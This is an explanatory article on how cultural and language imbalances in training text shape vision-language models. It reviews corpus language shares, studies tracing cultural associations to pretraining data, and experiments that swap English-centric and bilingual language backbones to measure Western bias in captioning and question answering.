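# How cultural bias in training text carries over into image captioning and image-text retrieval

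## Where text enters an image-text model, and what counts as cultural bias

Vision-language models are machine-learning systems that take in both images and text. Some write captions or answer questions about a picture. Others match pictures with text, which lets a search engine return photographs for a typed query. Developers train them mostly on material from the web, which covers some languages and cultures far more than others, and many of the models do better on pictures from North America and Europe than on those from elsewhere. Both the pictures and the words in the training data may contribute to this difference.

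The effect of training captions is hard to separate from the effect of the photographs paired with them. For example, in *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) gave two models a photograph of the Milad Tower in Tehran. The model trained only on English captions labelled it as the CN Tower in Toronto, which looks similar, while the model trained on captions in many languages got it right. The English captions may rarely have named the Milad Tower, or the photographs paired with them may rarely have shown it. The result fits either explanation because removing the other captions also removed their photographs.

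### Dual encoders and retrieval

A dual encoder has two neural networks, a vision encoder that turns an image into a vector (a long list of numbers) and a text encoder that does the same for text. Training places the vectors for an image and its caption close together in a shared space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, the best-known example, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

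Pouget and colleagues studied a close relative, SigLIP, whose training is easy to follow. The procedure takes about 16,000 pairs at a time, scales every vector to length one, and computes a similarity s between each image and each text in the batch, including all the wrong combinations. Each combination then contributes a penalty of

log(1 + exp(z(−t·s + b)))

where z is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatch, and t and b are numbers that the training adjusts. For a true pair the penalty falls as the similarity rises. For a mismatch it falls as the similarity drops. CLIP uses a different formula with the same aim. In both cases the captions are the only teaching signal, so a visual difference that no caption reflects does little to lower the penalty, and the vision encoder has little reason to register it.

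A retrieval system computes the vectors of all pictures in a collection in advance. When a text query arrives, the system encodes it and ranks the pictures by similarity. It can also start from a picture and rank texts. The usual score is recall at k, the share of queries for which the right item appears among the first k results. If 1,000 captions serve as queries, and the right photograph comes first for 450 and among the first ten for 800, recall at 1 is 45% and recall at 10 is 80%.

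Classification works the same way, with a list of labels in place of captions. For the landmark test, Pouget and colleagues used the English names of 884 landmarks as labels, and the model's answer was the name whose embedding was closest to the photograph's.

### Generative models and captioning

A generative vision-language model joins a vision encoder to a language model, called the language backbone, that has already learned from text alone. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) describes a typical design. Its vision encoder is SigLIP-2, a successor of the model above. A small network called a merger compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one vector, the same size as those the backbone uses for tokens (words or pieces of words). Qwen's engineers first train only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens, keeping the encoder and backbone frozen. They then train all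 three parts together on roughly a trillion tokens of mixed image-text and text-only data, before moving on to longer documents and videos.

To caption a picture, the model places the image vectors in the backbone's input together with an instruction such as "describe this image". The backbone then predicts the caption one token at a time, adding each token to the input before predicting the next. Every word therefore depends on both the image and which words usually follow one another in the backbone's training text.

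The parts of an image-text model can differ greatly in size. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, connected a vision encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion, and trained only the 50-million-parameter connector between them. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions about images, the system answered 56.8% of questions correctly with the images and 42.3% without them, compared with 12.2% for random guessing. The score without images measures the language prior, which is what a model can predict from text before it uses the picture. MMMU-Pro does not test culture, but the result shows how much a model's answers about images can depend on text.

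Some developers skip the separate text-only stage and train a single model from scratch on images interleaved with text, an approach called native multimodal pretraining. Even then, *More Than Seeing* (2026) explains, the training procedure scores the model's predictions only on the text tokens. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models pretrained on images and text together. The 12-billion-parameter version has no vision encoder and instead uses a single matrix multiplication to convert image patches into input for the language model.

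### Four points of entry

Text enters image-text models through text-only pretraining, the captions paired with images, the selection of those pairs, and the prompts, queries and scores people apply to the finished model.

Text-only pretraining matters most for generative models, whose backbones learn names, facts and associations before they receive any image. The languages of this text can differ from those of the captions. Manea and Libovický (2025), in *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey*, counted the two separately for 33 models. Llama 3.2 had eight languages in its text training and one in its image-text training, while PaliGemma had one in its text training and 109 in its image-text training.

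A dual encoder learns everything it knows about matching images and text from captions. For generative models, captions make up much of the fusion corpus, the paired images and text used to join a vision encoder to a backbone. Text has often shaped that vision encoder already, because it commonly comes from a dual encoder, as Meta FAIR's *Meta CLIP 2* (2025) points out. Captions may also be machine-written. Qwen's come mostly from Chinese and English web sources, and an earlier Qwen model rewrites them into fuller descriptions, which can pass that model's descriptive habits on to the next one.

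Text also affects which image-text pairs are selected for training, which is easier to overlook. CLIP's developers searched for pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). A photograph whose caption matched no query was excluded, whatever it showed. Many later datasets also keep only captions in a chosen language. MetaCLIP, an open reconstruction of CLIP's data, drew its queries from Wikipedia and from WordNet, a lexical database of English. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) criticises such methods for ignoring how visual content is distributed in the pool. The builders of the large public dataset LAION used CLIP itself as a filter, and *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) traces this filter back to a model trained on English pairs. The match scores of an English-trained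 model therefore helped determine which pairs many later models were trained on.

Finally, users and testers supply their own text. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that CLIP is more likely to prefer a wrong text to the right one when the wrong text contains more concrete words, so the wording of a query or a candidate caption can change a ranking. The choice of test captions can also have a large effect on a model's score. On a set of 3,600 photographs from around the world, Pouget and colleagues' English-only model ranked the right caption first for 50.6% of the photographs when the candidates were the set's English captions, and for 62.7% when they were English translations of captions that speakers of other languages had written after looking at the same photographs.

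Scoring can also introduce bias. Common caption metrics count overlapping words or characters, and Manea and Libovický note that these counts have different scales in different languages. *See It From My Perspective* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to judge whether free-form answers named the right object. The model agreed with human raters 88% to 89% of the time, which is good, but the remaining disagreements could favour one language.

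### Three senses of cultural bias

Researchers use "cultural bias" loosely. Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, reviewed 20 papers from a single year and found that many either did not define the term concretely or did not identify whom the bias affects. Papers that did define it described different faults. One meant lower performance on non-Western data, another meant a default to Western medicine in health advice, and a third included stereotypical associations.

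The simplest kind of cultural bias is unequal accuracy. On questions with a right answer, the model is correct more often for one culture's pictures than for another's. The Tehran error is an example.

A model can have a default point of view even where no single answer is right. Ananthram and colleagues used artworks that most English-speaking annotators had labelled with a positive emotion and most Chinese-speaking annotators with a negative one, or the reverse, and checked which group's reaction a model reproduced. In captioning, the default may lie in which parts of an image a description mentions. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines whether models trained in English tend to centre descriptions on the main object, while models trained in Japanese tend to describe the broader scene.

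In *Polytropos*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models describe 374 museum objects, fed each description to an image generator, and asked a separate model, the recogniser, to name the culture of the resulting image. The recogniser named the recorded culture for 55% to 59% of the generated images, compared with 52% of the original photographs. But it identified the specific object in only 0.49% of the generated images, compared with 2.67% of the photographs. On average, this process pushed objects towards the typical look of their culture, which is another kind of default. The recogniser did worst on objects from the Americas, naming the correct culture for only 32.8% of their generated images and often mistaking the work for European. The generator and the recogniser have their own biases, so these figures reflect the whole process and not the descriptions alone.

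Unequal associations are differences in the traits, roles or feelings that a model attaches to groups of people. *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck* (2025) summarises work by Ruggeri and Nozza, who found that pretrained models completed neutral visual descriptions with biased associations, particularly about women and minorities. Pouget and colleagues explicitly excluded this problem and studied only recognition. It makes sense to separate the two because progress on one can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. For example, a description full of stock features helps a reader guess the culture but also stereotypes it.

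### Country and language as stand-ins for culture

Almost no study observes culture directly. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of 90 papers, found that 37 used geographical region as a proxy for culture, 35 used language and 17 used both. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 375 papers on culture in language technology and found that dataset builders rely more on coarse proxies than on established social science frameworks. Image studies also rely on proxies. Ananthram and colleagues use where a photograph was taken, or the language of the person who labelled it, as a sign of culture, and they warn that this strips away nuance and may reinforce stereotypes.

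Language and country are both imperfect proxies for culture, for different reasons. French is spoken in Senegal as well as France, but studies that use French as a proxy tend to capture the culture of France. Egyptians may give their opinions online in English, and a language label would assign those opinions to another culture. Both examples come from *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), which still uses language as a proxy. Country labels average over everyone in a country. In Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from 63 countries, Pouget and colleagues' English-only model recognised 29.9% of items from homes with a monthly income under $200 and 62.4% from homes with more than $1,998. Part of an apparent gap between countries may therefore be a gap between poor and rich households. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*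 (2026) suggests treating such proxies as partial indicators of culture, which seems right, since a result about Chinese-language labels is evidence about East Asian culture only to the extent that the two coincide.

### The bias ratio

Ananthram and colleagues measure unequal accuracy by dividing a model's score on the Western half of a test by its score on the East Asian half. A ratio of 1 means the scores are equal. The ratio is convenient, but it doesn't show how high or low the scores are, as three hypothetical models illustrate.

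| Score on culture A | Score on culture B | Bias ratio | Gap in points | Errors on B per error on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 30 | 4 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The top two models have the same bias ratio, although one has a gap of 20 points and the other a gap of 30. The 50/50 model counts as unbiased, yet people from culture B would get more correct answers from the model that scores 90% and 60%. Ananthram and colleagues accept this because a model can be strong at a task for reasons unrelated to culture, and they want a measure that sets general strength aside. The ratio should therefore be read alongside the two underlying scores. For example, a model that guesses at random on a four-option test scores about 25% on both halves, so its ratio is about 1 and it counts as unbiased.

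The ratio is also a fair measure only if the two halves are equally hard. In Ananthram and colleagues' question-answering test, the questions for English-speaking countries and those for China come from different benchmarks, written by different people with different habits. A ratio above 1 could partly result from the questions for China being harder. Comparing two models' ratios on the same halves is safer, because both models answer the same questions.

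### Text-origin bias and visual-data bias

Text-origin bias is a difference between cultures in a model's results that would change if the training or input text changed and the pictures stayed the same. Visual-data bias is one that would change if the pictures changed and the text stayed comparable. To test whether the error on the Tehran tower comes from text, one could add articles about the tower to the backbone's training text, or give the existing photographs better captions, and see whether the error disappears. To test whether it comes from visual data, one could add photographs of the tower while keeping the amount and style of caption text about it constant.

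A low score on one culture's pictures does not show whether changing the training text or the training pictures would help, because web text and web pictures favor the same cultures. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, measured the geographic imbalance in three large image-text datasets. They took English captions that mention any of 20 common things, such as a house or a flag, used a language model to identify the country from place names in the caption, and discarded pictures that did not show the thing. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the pairs they could match to a country, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. A country's share rose with the size of its economy (correlation 0.82). The method misses every picture whose caption names no place, so the true shares may differ, but the pattern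 held across all three datasets.

Each of those pairs contains a caption and a picture, so a model trained on few Bolivian captions has also been trained on few Bolivian pictures. Either shortage can cause its poor score on Bolivian photographs. Changing the caption language changes the mix of both captions and pictures. In the Spanish captions that Basu and colleagues examined, South America's share was 26.4%.

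To separate the causes of bias, Ananthram and colleagues kept the images and the vision encoder fixed while they varied the backbone, the language of the prompt and the language of the fusion corpus. Any change in the bias ratio therefore came from text. However, text had also shaped the vision encoder, which came from CLIP and had learned from captions.

Language filters check only the text paired with a photograph, but they remove the photograph too. Any effect of the missing photographs on the model counts as visual-data bias, even though a rule about text caused it. The two kinds of bias can also overlap. If either more text or more pictures would be enough for a model to recognise the Milad Tower, each experiment removes the whole error, and the two shares add up to more than 100%. If the model needs both, neither experiment alone removes any of the error.

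## Cultural imbalance in text corpora and what language models learn from it

Language backbones learn mostly from web text, much of it from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) sampled 100,000 Common Crawl documents and found that 43.0% were in English. English has only 18.5% of the world's speakers, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026).

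The text that developers train on appears to contain an even larger share of English than the archive. Few developers publish their language mix, so Takase and Honda estimated it by having each model generate 100,000 texts with no prompt beyond a start marker, then running a language identifier on them. For Llama 2, whose developers did publish a mix, the method put the languages in roughly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match). This checks only the order, so the percentages estimated for the three models below are approximate.

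| Language | World's speakers | Common Crawl | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 3 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5% | 43.0% | 92.3% | 73.4% | 74.9% |
| Chinese | 14.3% | 4.1% | 2.6% | 22.8% | 3.1% |
| Spanish | 6.8% | 5.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| French | 3.8% | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Russian | 3.1% | 9.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Japanese | 1.5% | 4.2% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 1.1% |

Arabic has 4.1% of the world's speakers but 0.7% of Common Crawl's pages. The differences can be larger among smaller languages. In the 30-language part of the *TokEval* (2026) training mix, Russian had 266 times as much text as Tamil.

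The archive also differs from the web. Common Crawl counts only the main language of each HTML page it has collected. *www state of multilingualism*, from the internet language observatory OBDILCI, estimates that English and Chinese each account for about a fifth of all web pages. If that is right, English's share of the crawl is already about double its share of the web before any developer filters the data.

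Developers have reasons to limit the share of some languages in training data. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes an open model with a trillion parameters whose pretraining corpus was 4% multilingual data. Its developers found that lower-quality text in some languages, especially Arabic or Japanese, could considerably reduce the model's English and Chinese scores.

### Why language share is only a rough guide

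A language's share of a corpus does not show which places or customs the text describes. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag about 860,000 documents from CulturaX, a multilingual web corpus, for cultural content and location. Of the Spanish cultural documents with a location, 31.5% concerned Spain and 13.5% Mexico, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. In Portuguese, the former colony had the larger share, with 74.1% for Brazil and 10.7% for Portugal. In English, the United States had the largest share at 18.1%, and India (8.3%) appeared more often than the United Kingdom (4.5%).

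More Spanish text of the same kind would therefore teach a model more about Spain than about Bolivia. Sahu and colleagues also found that adding languages to a dataset increased the number of places it covered but soon stopped raising the proportion of cultural content. The tagger identified locations more reliably than cultural content. On English text, its agreement with human annotators was 0.94 for location and 0.27 for culture, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

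### How frequency becomes association

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training penalises it by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. Suppose a context c occurs n(c) times in the corpus, and the word w follows it n(c, w) times. The total penalty from that context is

−Σ n(c, w) · log p(w | c)

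summed over all words w. It is lowest when p(w | c) = n(c, w) / n(c), which is simply how often w follows c in the corpus.

A model that treated every context separately would match these frequencies for rare cultures as well as common ones, but real models share their parameters among all contexts. If the corpus contained 100,000 sentences about Japanese dinners and 50 about Togolese dinners, the same improvement per sentence would lower the total penalty 2,000 times as much for the Japanese ones. The model can already do fairly well on the Togolese sentences with words that fit dinners everywhere, such as "chicken" and "rice".

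### Tracing OLMo-7B's answers to its training text

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in OLMo-7B, a language model whose pretraining corpus, Dolma, is public and searchable. They had the model complete sentences about what a neighbour from a named culture probably likes to eat or is probably wearing. From 300 completions per topic for each of 110 cultures, they collected 2,370 different foods and 1,002 items of clothing.

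The MEMOED test measures how strongly an item is associated with a culture in Dolma. A document counts as evidence if it mentions both within 2,048 tokens, the most OLMo-7B processes at once, and names the culture at least as often as all other cultures combined. If it names the culture less often than that, but at least half as often as the others combined, the item and the culture must be mentioned within two sentences of each other. The culture's contribution score is the share of documents mentioning the item that count as evidence.

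Li and colleagues then compare the scores of all the cultures for which the model produced the item. They call the item's association with a culture memorised if that culture's score is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, as India's is for biryani. If the model produced the item for five cultures or fewer, the association with the highest-scoring culture counts as memorised if its score exceeds 1/110.

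Under these rules, an item that the model produced for six or seven cultures can never count as memorised, however strongly it is associated with one of them in Dolma. This is because no value in a set of n can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean, which is about 2.4 for seven values.

OLMo-7B memorised at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one clothing item for only 45. Cultures that appear in more documents had more memorised items, with rank correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The test produces part of this correlation, because a culture with more documents tends to get higher contribution scores.

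The mix of answers is better evidence because it depends less on the test. Generic items, which the model produced for at least half of the cultures, made up 4% of the distinct foods and 11% of the distinct clothes, but 79% of the food responses and 91% of the clothing responses. Memorised items made up 4.1% of the food responses and 0.8% of the clothing responses. The share of memorised items in the food responses ranged from 42.2% for Mexico to zero for Trinidad.

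Items from well-documented cultures also appeared in answers about other cultures, such as kimonos in answers about South Koreans. The more documents Dolma had about a culture's food or clothing, the more often that culture's memorised items appeared in answers about other cultures (correlations of 0.72 and 0.76).

The model gave little beyond generic answers about Trinidad, though such answers are often true. A neighbour from Trinidad probably does wear jeans, for example. The study covers only one model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-7B, and its evidence is correlational, since Li and colleagues did not retrain the model with more text about Trinidad to see whether its answers changed.

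### Arabic names that are also ordinary words

Rarity is not the only source of trouble. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, built CAMeL-2, a set of 58,086 Arab and Western entities, including foods, places, people and sports clubs, each in both Arabic and English. They inserted the names into posts from X, in the original Arabic and in English translation, and asked models to extract them. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had these accuracies:

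| Type of name | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Sports clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| Drinks | 82.7% | 78.2% | 99.1% | 97.7% |

The large gaps nearly vanished in English, but the small gap for food widened. Arab drinks did better than Western ones in both languages. In a second test, the models had to fill a blank that only an Arab entity fits. They gave Western entities the higher probability less often in English than in Arabic, except for food and drink, where the problem remained in both languages.

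English capitalizes names and Arabic does not, so names are easier to find in English whatever the model knows about them. Scores close to 100% also leave little room for a gap. These results therefore do not establish that the models know Arab culture better through English.

Naous and Xu then counted how often each Arab name occurs in mC4, a large web corpus. Accuracy was low for the rarest names and generally best for those with 1,000 to 100,000 occurrences. It fell again above a million occurrences, much more steeply in Arabic than in English. Many of these very frequent names are also ordinary words, such as the name of the dish makloube, which also means "flipped". On the most frequent Arab place names, most of the models reached nearly 90% accuracy when the name had one meaning, but even those with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% when it had several.

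Western names in Arabic text are mostly transliterations with no second meaning, so they don't have this problem, and the result looks like a preference for the West. Words from other languages that use the same script cause similar confusion. For example, the name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane matches the Persian word for "weight".

### Tokenisation and the case for more text

Tokenisation, the step that cuts text into tokens, may make the confusion worse. A common method starts with single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. A place name that is also a common adjective gets one token, so the model starts from the same vector for both meanings and can tell them apart only by the surrounding words.

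Naous and Xu found that models were least accurate on names encoded as a single token, particularly ambiguous ones, and more accurate on names split into several tokens. On single-token names, models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies did best and those with very large ones did much worse. The problem was clearest in ARBERT, a model trained only on Arabic, with a vocabulary of 93,000 tokens. But these models also differ in size, design and training text, so isolating the tokeniser's effect would require several versions of one model that differ only in their tokeniser.

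For this reason, adding more text in a language may not fully solve the problem. More Arabic text would give a model more examples of rare dishes and towns, but it would also add many more everyday uses of the ambiguous words, and a tokeniser fitted to that text would turn more of those words into single tokens.

More text does seem to improve factual knowledge. Takase and Honda compared Llama 3.1 with a version trained on a further 210 billion Japanese tokens. On one set of questions about Japan, the original scored 30.7 and the further-trained version scored 58.3. Across models, scores on Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the computation used to train on Japanese text, so each doubling of that computation raised scores by roughly the same amount. The fit was loose, explaining 57% of the variation in scores.

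A model can score higher on cultural questions in English because it handles English better overall, even if its cultural knowledge is no easier to reach in English. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested about 80 models on questions about local culture and on general questions, each in English and in one of 13 local languages. They used the gap between the two languages on general questions to measure how much better a model handles English overall. They then subtracted it from the gap on cultural questions to estimate which language gives better access to the cultural knowledge.

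On general questions, the odds of a correct answer were on average about 2.2 times as high in English as in the local language. For Telugu and Nepali, the local language trailed English by 1.22 log-odds on general questions but only 0.27 on cultural ones, and the difference of 0.95 is the local advantage. This advantage was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. Translation may explain some of it, because the general questions were written in English and the cultural ones in the local language, so any loss in translation would inflate the estimate. Native speakers checked the translated cultural questions, which reduces that risk.

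### Gaps in recent models

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models in July 2026 on 1,064 short factual questions written by native speakers from local sources in 11 languages. The main score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted answers that were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 68.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.5 with 55.6. Gemini's scores ranged from 79.7 on the French questions to 52.8 on the Japanese ones, with 74.9 on the English ones.

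The Japanese set is harder, so comparisons between models on the same set are safer. Doubao 2.0 Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, beat GPT-5.5 on the Chinese questions, 55.7 to 44.5, but lost on the Japanese ones, 27.6 to 48.0. This reversal suggests that the models differ in what they have learned about each culture, not only in general ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro also served as the judge, although it only had to check each answer against a reference.

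### What a vision-language model could inherit

A captioning model starts with the facts its language model has learned. If the language model has never connected the word "makloube" with a rice dish, and the image-text training doesn't supply the name, the caption may call the dish "rice with meat" even if the vision encoder represents it well.

The backbone's associations could have a similar effect. If "shirt" is a likely word for almost every culture, the language prior favours it over the name of a particular garment. This preference for generic words may be weaker in captioning, because the photograph provides evidence that was missing from OLMo-7B's prompts.

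Multiple-choice tests can hide gaps in a model's cultural knowledge, because the model only has to recognise the right answer rather than write its own, as captioning requires. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), GPT-OSS 120B answered 89.9% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but human evaluators judged only 3.4% of its answers to 59 open-ended questions fully correct.

When a prompt doesn't specify a culture, a language model may default to one culture's point of view. *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (2026) reports that the larger of two Mistral models filled several kinds of neutral prompt almost entirely with non-Haitian names, while the smaller one produced Haitian names more consistently.

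Training text can also favor one variety of English over another. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and found that the American ones dominated all six pretraining corpora they examined and all 21 datasets for later training. Models also wrote American English by default. Asking for British English shifted their output but did not always remove the default. Instructing a captioning model to adopt another culture's usage may therefore only partly work.

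## Replacing the language model: how the pretraining language mix changes image understanding

If a captioning model inherits cultural gaps from its language backbone, replacing the backbone should change how well the model handles pictures from different cultures. Ananthram and colleagues tested this in a 2025 ICLR paper. They trained six vision-language models with the same vision encoder and training recipe. Three used a backbone pretrained mostly on English text, and three used one pretrained on both English and Chinese.

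### Six models from two backbones

The backbones were Llama 2, from Meta, and Baichuan 2, from the Chinese company Baichuan. Both have 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and were trained on about 2 trillion tokens. Llama 2's training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese, while Baichuan 2's was a balanced mix of the two languages.

Ananthram and colleagues connected CLIP's vision encoder to the backbones using the recipe of LLaVA, an open model that takes little compute to train. Training starts with image captions and continues with questions and instructions about images. Throughout, each backbone's original weights stay fixed and only small added matrices change, which helps preserve what the backbone learned from text.

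The English fusion corpus contained 595,375 captioned web pictures and 157,712 machine-written instructions about photographs from MS-COCO, a widely used image collection. The Chinese corpus was a machine translation of the English one. A native speaker rated the quality of 50 sampled translations at an average of 3.76 out of 4. Half of the examples in the mixed corpus were in English and half in Chinese, and no picture appeared in both halves. All three corpora used the same pictures and differed only in their text.

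Pairing each backbone with each corpus gives six models. The models with an English corpus were prompted in English, those with a Chinese corpus in Chinese, and those with the mixed corpus in both languages.

### Objects, questions and artworks

The object-identification test used Dollar Street, the collection of household photographs. Each prompt paired a picture with the question "What object is in this image?", in English or Chinese, and the model gave a free-form answer. The Western half of the photographs came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and the East Asian half came from China. A broader version added seven Western European countries to the Western group, and Mongolia, South Korea, Vietnam, Cambodia and Thailand to the East Asian group.

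The question-answering test gave four answer choices per question. For the English-speaking countries it used A-OKVQA, in which English-speaking crowd workers wrote questions about MS-COCO photographs. For China it used CVQA, for which people from 28 countries chose pictures relevant to their own culture and wrote questions about them. A broader version added CVQA questions from Spain, France, Ireland and Norway to the Western half and from Mongolia, South Korea and Japan to the East Asian half. The Chinese versions of the questions came from Google Translate.

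The artwork test used ArtELingo, a set of 80,000 works, mostly by Western artists. Each work has five annotations in English and five in Chinese naming the emotion it evokes. Ananthram and colleagues kept works on which at least three speakers of a language agreed, and compared the model's answers with each group's labels. They also reported results for works that one group found positive and the other negative. On this subset, a ratio above 1 means that the model agrees with English speakers more often than with Chinese speakers. Harder pictures in one half cannot explain the ratio, because both halves contain the same pictures.

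### What changed with the backbone

The table covers the models whose fusion corpus is in one language, evaluated on the narrower set of countries. Each pair of scores gives the percentage for the Western half, then the East Asian half. The p-value is the probability of a change in the ratio at least this large if the backbone made no difference.

| Test | Prompt | Llama 2 scores | Llama 2 ratio | Baichuan 2 scores | Baichuan 2 ratio | p-value |
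|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | English | 81.2 / 72.1 | 1.13 | 75.7 / 70.5 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Objects | Chinese | 60.8 / 52.9 | 1.15 | 69.7 / 58.5 | 1.19 | 0.27 |
| Questions | English | 64.4 / 43.4 | 1.48 | 62.0 / 42.8 | 1.45 | 0.70 |
| Questions | Chinese | 51.0 / 34.1 | 1.50 | 55.5 / 47.6 | 1.17 | 0.04 |
| Artworks, opposite emotions | English | 24.9 / 7.2 | 3.45 | 24.1 / 8.9 | 2.71 | 0.08 |
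| Artworks, opposite emotions | Chinese | 20.7 / 8.4 | 2.47 | 30.6 / 24.9 | 1.23 | <0.001 |
| All artworks | English | 29.2 / 13.3 | 2.20 | 29.1 / 14.7 | 1.98 | <0.001 |
| All artworks | Chinese | 23.3 / 12.8 | 1.82 | 36.7 / 31.8 | 1.16 | <0.001 |

With Chinese prompts, the bilingual backbone cut the ratio from 1.50 to 1.17 on questions and from 2.47 to 1.23 on the artworks with opposite emotions. Scores rose on both halves, and the ratio fell because they rose much more on the East Asian half than on the Western one. Accuracy on questions about China, for example, rose from 34.1% to 47.6%.

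The evidence is much stronger for artworks than for questions. Ananthram and colleagues made twelve such comparisons between backbones, so one p-value of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. On the broader set of countries, the ratio for questions fell only from 1.29 to 1.16 (p = 0.22).

With English prompts, the effects were small. The ratio for the artworks with opposite emotions fell from 3.45 to 2.71, but agreement with Chinese speakers rose by only 1.7 percentage points. Ananthram and colleagues describe this drop in the ratio as significant in their main text, although the p-value in their appendix is 0.08. The smaller drop for all artworks, from 2.20 to 1.98, was significant. The ratio for questions barely changed.

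The choice of language model had no significant effect on object identification in either language. This may be because words like "toothbrush" are common in any large corpus, so success depends mainly on the vision encoder. In the Baichuan 2 models, switching the prompt and fusion corpus from English to Chinese made the Western bias worse. Accuracy fell by 12 points on Chinese homes and 6 on Western homes, so the ratio of Western to Chinese accuracy rose from 1.07 to 1.19 (p = 0.035).

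### Adding a second language to the fusion corpus

The benefit of a bilingual backbone under English prompts disappears when the fusion corpus is mixed. These are the bias ratios for the artworks:

| Artworks | Prompt | Llama 2, one language | Llama 2, mixed | Baichuan 2, one language | Baichuan 2, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite emotions | English | 3.45 | 4.39 | 2.71 | 5.50 |
| Opposite emotions | Chinese | 2.47 | 2.12 | 1.23 | 1.19 |
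| All | English | 2.20 | 2.65 | 1.98 | 3.39 |
| All | Chinese | 1.82 | 1.40 | 1.16 | 1.18 |

With a mixed fusion corpus and English prompts, the Baichuan 2 model had a stronger Western bias than the Llama 2 model. So more Chinese in pretraining reduces bias under English prompts only when the fusion corpus is English-only. Under Chinese prompts, it reduces bias with either kind of corpus.

Ananthram and colleagues conclude that a mixed corpus ties each prompt language more closely to the viewpoint of its speakers. The underlying scores support this only in part. In the Baichuan 2 model with English prompts, agreement with Chinese speakers on the opposite-emotion works fell from 8.9% to 4.0%, but agreement with English speakers also fell, from 24.1% to 22.1%. The ratio of English to Chinese agreement roughly doubled because the Chinese figure was already small, so a drop of about five percentage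 points more than halved it.

Using a bilingual fusion corpus made no consistent difference to the bias in object identification or visual question answering. Ananthram and colleagues infer that such a corpus cannot replace a backbone pretrained on a large amount of Chinese text. They suggest that short captions contain little cultural knowledge, and translated ones even less. Their experiment supports the point only for translated text, because it included no captions by Chinese writers who had looked at the images.

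The mixed-corpus models best isolate the effect of prompt language because the same trained model answers in both languages, whereas in the other models the language of the fusion corpus changes along with the prompt. Switching the mixed-corpus Baichuan 2 model from English to Chinese prompts lowered its ratio on questions from 1.48 to 1.20 and raised its accuracy on the questions about China from 38.3% to 43.4%. In the Llama 2 model, the same switch raised the ratio from 1.44 to 1.59. So prompting in Chinese helped with questions only when the backbone had been trained on a lot of Chinese text.

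For the artworks, the right target may be a ratio well below 1 rather than 1, because someone who asks in Chinese what emotion a painting evokes might expect the answer to match Chinese speakers' reactions. Even the best model, at 1.19, agreed slightly more often with English speakers.

### Chinese prompts in off-the-shelf models

Ananthram and colleagues also tested six models from other developers, and more than 90% of the models had a Western bias on each task. Five of the six wrote Chinese well enough to answer in both languages. Chinese prompts lowered the ratio in 15 of the 30 combinations of these five models and six sets of pictures.

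Even this count overstates the improvement. In one of the 15 cases, a version of LLaVA built on the Mistral language model identified only 0.4% of the objects in each half when prompted in Chinese, so its ratio is meaningless. In 13 of the 15, the score on the East Asian half fell, and the ratio improved only because the Western score fell by a larger proportion. For example, Qwen-VL's ratio on questions fell from 1.23 to 1.07, while its accuracy on the questions about China fell from 62.1% to 59.2%.

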